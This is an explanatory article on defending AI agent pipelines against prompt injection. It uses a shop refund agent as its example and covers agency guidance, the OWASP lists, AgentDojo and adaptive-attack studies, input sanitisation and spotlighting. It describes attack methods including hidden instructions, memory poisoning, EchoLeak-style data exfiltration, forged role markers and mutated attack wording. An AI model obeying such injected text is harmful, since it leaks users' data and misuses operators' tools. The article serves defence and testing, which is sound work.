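# Defending AI agent pipelines against injected instructions: input sanitisation, role checks, instruction verification, monitoring and audits

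## Agent pipelines, prompt injection and the recommended defences

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a payment. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator (the organisation running it) or its user did not intend. Agents are especially exposed because they routinely read a lot of text written by strangers, and anyone who can get text to an agent can try to redirect it. Security agencies and industry bodies now recommend much the same defences. They advise operators to clean and screen what the model reads, use models trained by their developers to rank some sources of instructions above others, check each action before it runs, log what happens and look for anomalies, and audit the whole system periodically.

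*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies and released in May 2026, describes an agentic system as a language model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The agent pipeline is the whole chain of inputs, models, tools, memory and other agents through which a task passes. Most of the defences are in that chain but outside the model.

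### One ticket, from inbox to refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to clear its support queue. The shop is the operator, and the user is a support clerk who starts the agent each morning. The customers who write in are neither operators nor users.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Software in the pipeline assembles the model's input, starting with the system instructions. These are the operator's standing orders to the model: be polite, refund damaged goods within thirty days, and pass anything unusual to a person. The software then adds the clerk's request to deal with the next ticket, followed by the customer's ticket.

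The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests an account lookup for this order number. The model cannot open the database itself, so ordinary software runs the query with credentials that the shop issued to the agent and adds the result below the earlier text. The model then processes the longer text and makes a second tool call, for a £40 refund, which the payment software pays. The model then replies to the customer and may save a note to memory for the next time this customer writes. The ordered record of these inputs, outputs, tool calls and results is the trace of the run.

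The ticket is the obvious place where untrusted content enters, meaning text that neither the operator nor the user wrote or vouched for. The account record can also carry it, because although the record comes from the shop's own database, the customer typed the delivery notes and every earlier complaint in it. If the agent checks a courier's tracking page or searches the web, that text joins the input too, and ASD's ACSC and its partners single out web search as a route for injection. They also warn that a connected tool can send "potentially arbitrary instructions back to the LLM" (large language model). A shop that plugs in somebody else's scheduling or translation service is therefore letting another party add text to the model's input.

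Memory poses a different problem because it separates the attack from its effect. An agent can write a note after reading a hostile ticket and retrieve it weeks later, when it looks like the shop's own record. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack of this type on Google's Gemini, in which planted text entered the model's long-term memory and still influenced its behaviour weeks later.

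Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker is the model's user and types the instructions in. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive inside content that the agent reads while working for someone else. The same sentence can be either, depending on how a shop sets up its system. It is direct if a customer types it into the chat window on the shop's website, because the customer is then the user, and indirect if the customer puts it in a ticket that a clerk's agent later opens.

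Indirect injection is the more worrying form for agents because the attacker needs no access to the system and the user has done nothing wrong. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions into an organisation. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the assistant instead compiles earlier emails and attachments and sends them out, using the employee's permissions. In the shop example, the clerk would also have done nothing wrong, and might notice a problem only on seeing the month's refund total.

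### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

This looks familiar to anyone who has secured websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years many websites built their queries by inserting visitors' input directly into a command. If a visitor typed SQL, the database ran it, so an attacker could read or alter the entire database through a single input field.

The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure from that template alone. The visitor's text is inserted afterwards as a value, so the database treats a surname as a surname even if it looks like a command. This is a good fix because it does not depend on recognising attacks, so nobody has to maintain a list of suspicious phrases or guess the visitor's intent.

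Nobody has the same thing for language models, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the post in December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote it because he kept meeting experienced web security people who thought the two problems were alike. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model uses all of its text to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The shop's standing orders, the clerk's request, the ticket and the account record reach the model as a single sequence, with no blank to put the ticket in.

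Developers can imitate a separation between instructions and data by putting the ticket between markers and stating in the system instructions that everything between them is data. But the markers and the statement are also tokens, and how much they affect the prediction depends on the model's training. David C makes the same objection to detecting injections and to training models to prefer real instructions, arguing that both impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in.

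He defines the problem in a slightly unusual but useful way, as the fault of developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt and then treat the response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. On that view, the shop made its mistake when it set up the payment software to make any payment specified in the model's output, and the malicious ticket only exploits that mistake.

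The argument establishes only that nothing in the way a language model works rules out a ticket acting as an instruction. It leaves open how often a well-trained model would actually go wrong, and a model that fails on one in a hundred thousand hostile tickets is far less risky than one that fails on one in ten. David C mostly hedges accordingly. He writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that there is "a good chance" of this. At one point he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated, but his reasoning supports only the hedged claim.

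Even the hedged version is bad enough for the shop. Tickets are free to send, so an attacker whose wording fails can try again with different wording. A low failure rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring than it would be for accidents, which do not adapt. An engineer who uses parameterised queries does not have to quote a failure rate for SQL injection.

David C also worries that generative AI may repeat the history of SQL injection, with companies building it into most of their applications before they think about injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was at the core of many websites and few had dealt with the problem. A decade of breaches then pushed the industry into better defaults. If anything, the comparison is too optimistic, because SQL injection had a fix that developers could adopt.

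### The confused deputy

David C replaces the SQL comparison with an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. In this kind of attack, someone without certain privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. The shop's agent fits this description closely. The agent is allowed to issue refunds and the customer isn't, but the customer's words can lead the agent to request one. The payment software checks the agent's permission, so the request passes and the refund is paid.

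In conventional software, engineers can fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it use the requester's authority instead of its own. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix to the model reliably stops it from confusing whose instructions it is carrying out. He argues that engineers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and accept that some risk will remain. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

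Once the model can call tools, David C estimates the damage from an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The shop should therefore consider what a hostile stranger could do with its account lookup and refund tools. If the lookup can open any customer's record, not just the one on the ticket, and the payment software doesn't cap refunds, only the system instructions protect the money.

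He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A customer can view their own orders and ask for a refund, so an agent with a customer's ticket in its input should be able to do only that.

The rule is simple, but taken literally it allows the agent only to ask for refunds, when the shop bought it to grant them. The shop can recover some of the agent's value by having ordinary software make the decision. That software could release the money when the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle and the sum matches the order, regardless of what the model writes. This is a policy check, a rule that software outside the model enforces and that no wording in a ticket can override. But it only covers cases that somebody could write a rule for in advance, and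 a photograph of a cracked kettle is not one of them. For those cases, a clerk has to look or the shop has to accept some losses.

The six agencies' guidance also gives an example of the confused deputy, set in procurement. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action under its own identity.

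ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe a support-ticket scenario that resembles the refund example but involves no injected text. The attacker breaks into a third-party scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up, and poor separation lets the attacker reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Narrow permissions and fresh permission checks would have limited the harm, as they would after a successful injection. Because they help against several kinds of failure, there is an argument for spending on them before a filter that only helps against hostile tickets.

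### Who recommends what

David C's advice has four steps, which he aligned with a European standard for the security of AI systems. The first is awareness. Developers need to know that this class of vulnerability exists, and whoever owns the risk needs to know that no product will remove it. The second is secure design, where he prioritises deterministic safeguards (ordinary software that constrains what the system can do) over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. The third, which he calls making it harder, covers techniques such as marking out the data in a prompt. He is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another phrasing, and even more wary of vendors who claim to "stop" injection. The fourth is monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

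The joint guidance is broader. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May 2026, having written it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies group their recommendations into design, development, deployment and operation. For inputs, they advise validation, sanitisation (removing, escaping or transforming parts of an input before the model reads it) and filters for injected instructions, and they expect these to "partially mitigate many common risks". They put much more weight on monitoring, human approval for high-impact actions, and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs.

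Their general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, which is stricter than many companies will like. The refund agent would probably meet this standard if it had a low refund limit and access to one account at a time, but surely not if it had full access to the customer database and the payment system.

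The document is less helpful as a guide to priorities. It contains well over a hundred recommendations, from rate limits to cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, which a bank could work through but a shop with one engineer could not. The agencies give no figures for what any recommendation costs or how much it achieves, partly because, they say, methods for evaluating agent security are still so immature that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". David C's employer co-wrote the guidance, so it does not count as independent confirmation of his post.

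The other main source of advice is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of security risks developers have long used as checklists. Two of its lists now apply to agents. OWASP (2025) released one of them, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, that December. More than 100 people contributed, and the review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

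*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, with incidents for most of them. Prompt injection has no entry of its own because it is involved in many of the others. In the shop, a ticket that diverts the agent from its task is "agent goal hijack", the top entry. The improper refund that follows is tool misuse, and the agent's overly broad credentials come under identity and privilege abuse. A poisoned customer note is memory and context poisoning. If the clerk approves a fraudulent refund because the agent's summary sounded confident, that is human-agent trust exploitation. The remaining entries are supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* identifies "least agency" as a principle behind the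 list, meaning that an agent should have only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This goes further than least privilege, since an agent with modest access can still act too freely with it.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's older list, which covers language-model applications in general, came out in August and ranks prompt injection first for the third edition running. A ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database.

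That may be right, but the count would be the same if attackers had mostly not tried yet, or if organisations recorded the leaked data but never traced it back to the text that caused the leak. There is some evidence of interest from attackers. In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the US non-profit Center for Internet Security reported in March that attackers were already testing injections to steal information and gain access to systems. Still, the top ranking rests far more on expert judgement than on a record of losses, which matters to a shop deciding how much to spend.

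The case for limiting what agents can do has stronger support. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third in the new edition of its list. In the press release for that edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion matches the incident record most clearly on this risk. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can reach and do. David C had already reached the same conclusion by reasoning about tokens.

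The table shows where each recommended control acts in the refund example. A detector is a separate program or model that labels whether an input contains an injection. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that a model is trained to follow when their instructions conflict. The agencies use "instruction hierarchy" more loosely, to mean the way a developer structures the prompt. Red teaming is a test in which friendly attackers try to break the system.

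| Control | Where it acts in the refund example | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and sanitisation | On the ticket and its attachments, before the model reads them | ASD's ACSC, Sotiropoulos |
| Detectors | On the ticket, and again on the account record and other tool results | ASD's ACSC |
| Instruction hierarchy and marking of data | Inside the model, while it processes the shop's orders, the clerk's request and the ticket together | David C (marking), ASD's ACSC (hierarchy) |
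| Least privilege and policy checks | At each tool call: which account the lookup may open, how large a refund may be | David C, ASD's ACSC, Sotiropoulos |
| Verification of instructions and human approval | Between the model's refund request and the payment | ASD's ACSC, Sotiropoulos |
| Logging and anomaly detection | Along the whole trace, from the ticket's arrival to the reply | David C, ASD's ACSC, Sotiropoulos |
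| Periodic audits and red teaming | Between runs, on stored traces, the agent's credentials and the connected tools | ASD's ACSC, Sotiropoulos |

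## How the defences are tested

Researchers who build and attack these defences mostly report their results using three measures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector or monitor wrongly flags. The agency guidance in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives no figures for how well any of its recommendations work.

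An attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because the shop could cut its rate to zero by having the agent refuse every ticket.

### How AgentDojo produces the numbers

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most popular benchmarks for injection defences. It simulates four environments filled with dummy data: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. In each test the agent gets a user task, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. The test software also plants attack text somewhere the agent will read it, such as the body of an email, with instructions for an injected task, such as sending a security code to an outsider. The agent works with simulated tools, and its tool calls change the simulated inbox or bank account.

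The benchmark pairs every user task with every injected task in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has grown since then, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 combinations.

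An ordinary program scores each run by inspecting the simulated environment to see whether the agent paid the right bill and whether the security code left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The benchmark reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent solves the user task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injected task.

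In the 2024 results, GPT-4o solved 69% of user tasks with no attack present. Under a generic attack, it solved 50% and carried out the attacker's task in 48% of cases. Command-R+ had an attack success rate of 1%, but it solved only about 25% of the user tasks. A low attack success rate can simply reflect limited ability, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out.

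The attack success rate also counts every attacker's goal equally. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran tests on AgentDojo and added some more harmful goals. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, five injected tasks have an average success rate of 57%. One of the five is sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another is stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. An operator would want to know each task's success rate, since a small chance of the ransom attack could matter more than a large chance of the email.

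### False alarms when attacks are rare

AgentDojo doesn't score false positives separately. They lower measured utility, because the pipeline aborts a run when its detector flags a tool result. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the detector they tried had so many false positives that it significantly reduced utility.

Even a false-positive rate that sounds low can cause this. Suppose the shop's agent reads 100,000 tool results, 10 of which carry an injection, and its detector catches 95% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, the detector flags 9.5 of the 10 injections and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless results. A clerk who investigates every alarm would go through about 105 false ones for each real one, and would probably soon stop investigating.

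A better catch rate hardly helps here. Catching every injection would raise the expected number of true alarms from 9.5 to 10, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alarms. This result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 in 100,000 results carry injections. If 1,000 did, true and false alarms would be roughly equal in number with the original detector.

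The shop could have software stop the agent at every alarm instead of using a clerk, but false alarms would then interrupt customers' tasks. If a task involves reading 20 tool results and false alarms occur independently, a 1% false-positive rate per result interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks.

A detector's false alarms show up only in benchmark runs without attacks, because every attack run contains an injection. Reports of a detector's attack success rate should therefore always include its benign utility.

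### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker can adjust to the defence, for example by trying an attack, looking at the result and revising the attack.

Static tests are cheap (a full run of AgentDojo's 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024), anyone can repeat them, and every defence faces the same attacks. They are good at eliminating defences that can't stop even known attacks. But developers can read the attacks in advance, so a defence may pass by recognising wording that real attackers won't use.

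Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo as a framework to which researchers would add new attacks, and wrote that they did not mean it to be a static benchmark. Many developers of defences have nevertheless run only the attacks that came with it and reported the results.

CAISI tested how much adapting attacks to a specific model increases their success, using Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of cases in the Workspace environment. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the red teamers had not designed them for those environments. Since the model was unchanged, the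 11% rate mostly reflected the weakness of the ready-made attacks.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

The largest test of this kind covers defences as well as models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and published the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. Some of the 12 change the wording of the prompt, some train the model to resist, and others add a detector or a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

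The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Once testers could adapt their attacks, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The team tested eight defences on AgentDojo, allowing an automated search up to 800 queries to find a working attack for each test case. The median number of queries to a first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence.

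Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini had an attack success rate of 0% against AgentDojo's standard static attack and 75% against the automated search. A researcher who tested a defence on this model with only the static attack would therefore have measured 0%, and might have credited the defence even if it did nothing. When seven defences were added one at a time, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Some of them probably helped this model a bit, though Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search budget to raise these rates.

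The detectors also reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% with no defence to between 39% and 72%, depending on which of the four was used. Defences based on prompt wording mostly preserved utility, but the team found that they added no robustness.

The study also included a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its tool calls live and revised their text. They beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

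This comparison somewhat overstates how well the humans did relative to the search, because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker, whereas the search ran only once on each scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. In several challenges, submissions succeeded more often with a defence on than with it off. Differences in who submitted what seem a more likely explanation than the defence making things worse. A contest like this provides good evidence that a defence can be beaten, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would be.

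### What the twelve-defence study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not comparable across the 12 defences, so the study is not a basis for ranking them. They mostly followed each defence's original evaluation, which means the benchmarks and attacks differ.

They also tested each defence in isolation, whereas the agencies recommend using many together. They write that stacking detectors failed to stop their attacks, but give no separate figures. Their closest results come from a model trained to resist injections, which they paired with each of seven other defences. The search succeeded against these pairs in 64% to 99% of cases. These results are discouraging, but they don't cover a pipeline that also has refund limits and a clerk who approves large payments.

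The third caveat is that the team deliberately gave the attacker a generous budget, because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. For detectors, the search even received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a stranger who writes to the shop sees at most a reply and perhaps a refund.

Testing a defence against an attacker with a day of rented computing is a reasonable way to check a claim of security, since a defence that fails this test will also fail against a motivated criminal. For a shop trying to estimate next year's losses, a test with a weaker attacker is more relevant.

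*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on ten defences and five models. Its automated attacker is told only whether each attempt worked, not which defence is in place. The paper criticises the 12-defence study for relying on humans in ways that others can't reproduce. That seems only partly fair, since automated methods produced most of the rates above 90%.

Even with the weaker attacker, static tests often greatly overstated protection. On GPT-4o mini, attacks against PIGuard, a detector, succeeded 0% of the time in the static test and 28% in the adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues' stronger attacker succeeded 71% of the time against it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither 28% nor 71% is the detector's "true" rate, and the gap between them can't be attributed to the attacker's strength alone because the models differ.

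An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Its attacks bypassed all eight defences tested, with success rates consistently over 50%.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open and told the agent to do whatever some piece of content required. In the shop, "Deal with the next ticket" is a request of this type.

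Some defences held up in their tests, especially ones that restrict what the agent may do. Nasr and colleagues left one family of these out of their 12-defence study, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads untrusted content. Their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or a detector to recognise injections, but it has very little bearing on the deterministic safeguards that David C of the NCSC prefers.

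### One round or fifteen

Part of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from having more than one try. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates this from the rest of the advantage by scoring the same attacks after one round and after 15.

Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios, with one language model as the attacker and another as the defender. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles. The defender has a task to do and a rule to follow, such as keeping a code out of its replies. The attacker can see the defender's earlier responses, but the defender starts each round with no memory of the last, as an agent does when it opens a new ticket.

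| Defender | Attack success rate after 1 round | After up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, where the team stopped to save computing costs. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues has slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

A one-round test would have shown almost nothing wrong with these models, and it would not have shown how differently they fail. In a larger follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a protected password in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, the attacker forged an official-looking update, which deceived Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and the other two models almost never.

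The extra rounds helped the attacker because it learned from them. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one that couldn't see them won none of 36, though both had 15 attempts.

Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences and found that they worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against a different one. A static test built from attacks recorded against another model may therefore be much too easy.

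Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender in the benchmark had only five contests, and the models produced text without running any real tools. The difference between one round and 15 is large enough to trust despite these weaknesses, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small, and Jain and colleagues say it is not statistically significant.

### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

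An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Suppose each hostile ticket has a 1% chance of getting an improper refund, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 tickets succeeds is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 tickets it is about 95%. If the chance per ticket were one in 100,000, the chance of at least one success in 100 tickets would be only about 0.1%.

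Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The measured rates are lower probably because the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. Attacks succeed early in the easy cases, but may keep failing in the others however often the attacker tries.

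CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated its five injected tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have been close to 100% if the attempts had been independent. The formula is therefore a rough guide, which overstates the danger when some cases are nearly immune and understates it when the attacker learns between attempts.

The success rate of injection attacks depends on the setting as much as on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

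Public competitions produce many more attempts. Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan describes one where 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. With that many attempts, even very robust models would be likely to fail at least once. The differences between the models are more informative, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes these as sharp and not uniformly related to capability. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold.

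The shop can limit how many attempts an attacker gets by capping the number of tickets one customer may send in a day and by suspending automatic refunds for an account after a few suspicious requests. In the example above, holding the attacker to ten tickets instead of 100 would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from about 63% to about 10%. Neither measure makes any single ticket safer, though, and an attacker can open more accounts.

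## Validating, cleaning and encoding inputs

Software can make a ticket safer before the model reads it by rejecting it if it is malformed, deleting parts of it or changing its form. The simplest of these steps are ordinary engineering, require very few resources, and block a few kinds of attack almost completely. They don't help against a plain English sentence that tells the agent to do something, so researchers have also tried marking, encoding and rewriting the text, with mixed results.

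### Checks that ordinary software can make

Validation works best on fields that should hold one kind of value. The shop's software checks an order number, date or refund amount against a rule for type, length and format, then passes it on unchanged or rejects it. If an order number must be eight digits, no instruction fits in the field. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) adds logical rules, such as requiring an age to be between 0 and 120 or a city to exist.

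Validation can't show that a well-formed value is true. A bank account number may have the right number of digits and still belong to a thief. Validation also does little for free text, which makes up most of a ticket. The shop could cap tickets at 2,000 characters, but an attacker's instruction may be only one sentence long.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways of writing what looks like the same text. Normalising software converts these variants to one standard form, for example by turning full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones. It can also delete characters that have no visible shape. Normalisation matters mainly for the later steps, which compare characters and work reliably only if each word has one spelling.

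Normalisation doesn't merge lookalike letters from different alphabets, and it leaves a hostile sentence in plain characters unchanged. It can also damage legitimate text. One common form, NFKC, turns ½ into the three characters 1⁄2, so a 1½-litre kettle becomes an 11⁄2-litre kettle. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible joining characters for correct spelling, so a shop whose customers write in them shouldn't delete every invisible character.

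The next step is to strip the markup. Web pages and many emails arrive as HTML, which can contain text that readers never see, such as comments or white letters on a white background. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. The software extracts only the text a person would see. To do this properly, it has to work out how the page will look, because styling determines which text is visible.

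Stripping an input to its visible text means that a person and the model read the same thing, so an attacker has to put the instruction somewhere a person might notice it. Often no person is looking, though, and visible instructions get through. Stripping also removes link addresses, table structure and image descriptions, some of which a web-browsing agent needs.

The last of these basic steps is escaping role markers, the special tokens in a chat model's input that show where the system instructions, the user's turn and each tool result begin. If a ticket contains these markers and the software passes them on as real ones, the model can mistake part of the ticket for a message from the shop or the clerk. Escaping software converts the markers to ordinary characters or replaces them with a placeholder. It has to run after normalisation, which can turn unusual characters into the ones that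 make up a marker.

Forged markers are worth removing because they can make attacks succeed more often. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, ran two kinds of attack on an undefended Qwen3-8B agent in AgentDojo. In the Workspace environment, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 2% of cases and an attack with forged chat turns in 24.5%. In the Slack environment, the rates were 44.8% and 64.8%. Escaping the markers does not, however, stop a ticket that claims in ordinary words to come from the shop's management.

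Researchers seldom test these basic steps one at a time, so there is little evidence on how many attacks each would stop. The main reasons to use them are that they take little effort and compute, and that nobody sending a genuine ticket needs hidden text or role markers.

### Why lists of bad phrases fail

A deny-list blocks any input that contains a phrase known from earlier attacks. David C warned against this technique.

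A model has a small, fixed set of role markers, chosen by its developer, so software can find all of them. Injected instructions are harder to filter because nobody can list every sentence that a language model might act on. Such models are useful because they respond to requests in any wording, including an attacker's.

Rewording an attack also takes very little effort, and it can make the attack stronger as well as different from the original. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test that started with a weak attack on Gemini 2.0. A program with no knowledge of language made random changes to the attack's spelling and kept the versions that worked best. After 100 rounds, the success rate on held-out prompts had risen from 4% to 32%.

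Deny-lists also catch honest customers. "Please ignore my previous message, I've found the receipt" is a perfectly normal thing to write to a shop.

A detector trained on many examples can recognise injected instructions even when their wording is not on any list, but it only flags the text, and the pipeline still has to handle it. The methods below instead try to make the text safe to read.

### Spotlighting: marking and encoding untrusted text

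Spotlighting doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The pipeline transforms all untrusted text in a way that the model can pick up on, and the system instructions describe the transformation and forbid the model from following any instruction in text that has it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, developed it at Microsoft and described three variants:

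- Delimiting puts a special marker before the text and another after it.
- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so that the signal runs through the whole text. "The kettle arrived broken" becomes "The^kettle^arrived^broken".
- Encoding converts the whole text into another notation, such as Base64, which writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64. "kettle" becomes "a2V0dGxl". The text grows by a third and people can no longer read it, but a capable model can decode it while doing its task.

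Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents. Each contained an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword, and an attack counted as successful only if the model did exactly that. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the older text-davinci-003. The table gives attack success rates, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

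| Variant and task | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, summarising | about 40% | 50–60% | lowest of the three |
| Delimiting, summarising | – | about 30% | – |
| Datamarking, summarising | 0.0% | 3.1% | – |
| Datamarking, answering questions | 0.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Base64 encoding, summarising | – | 0.0% | – |
| Base64 encoding, answering questions | – | 1.8% | – |

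Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to take no instructions from the document had almost no effect on its own, so most of the protection seems to have come from the transformations.

Datamarking did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language benchmarks, including question answering and sentiment analysis. The same model did much worse with Base64 encoding, making decoding mistakes and sometimes inventing content, while GPT-4 did as well on most of the benchmarks as it did without encoding. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against delimiting because it depends on the attacker not knowing the markers.

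They also suggest changing the marker for every request. If the software picks k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing the marker. For a five-character marker drawn from a set of ten characters, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

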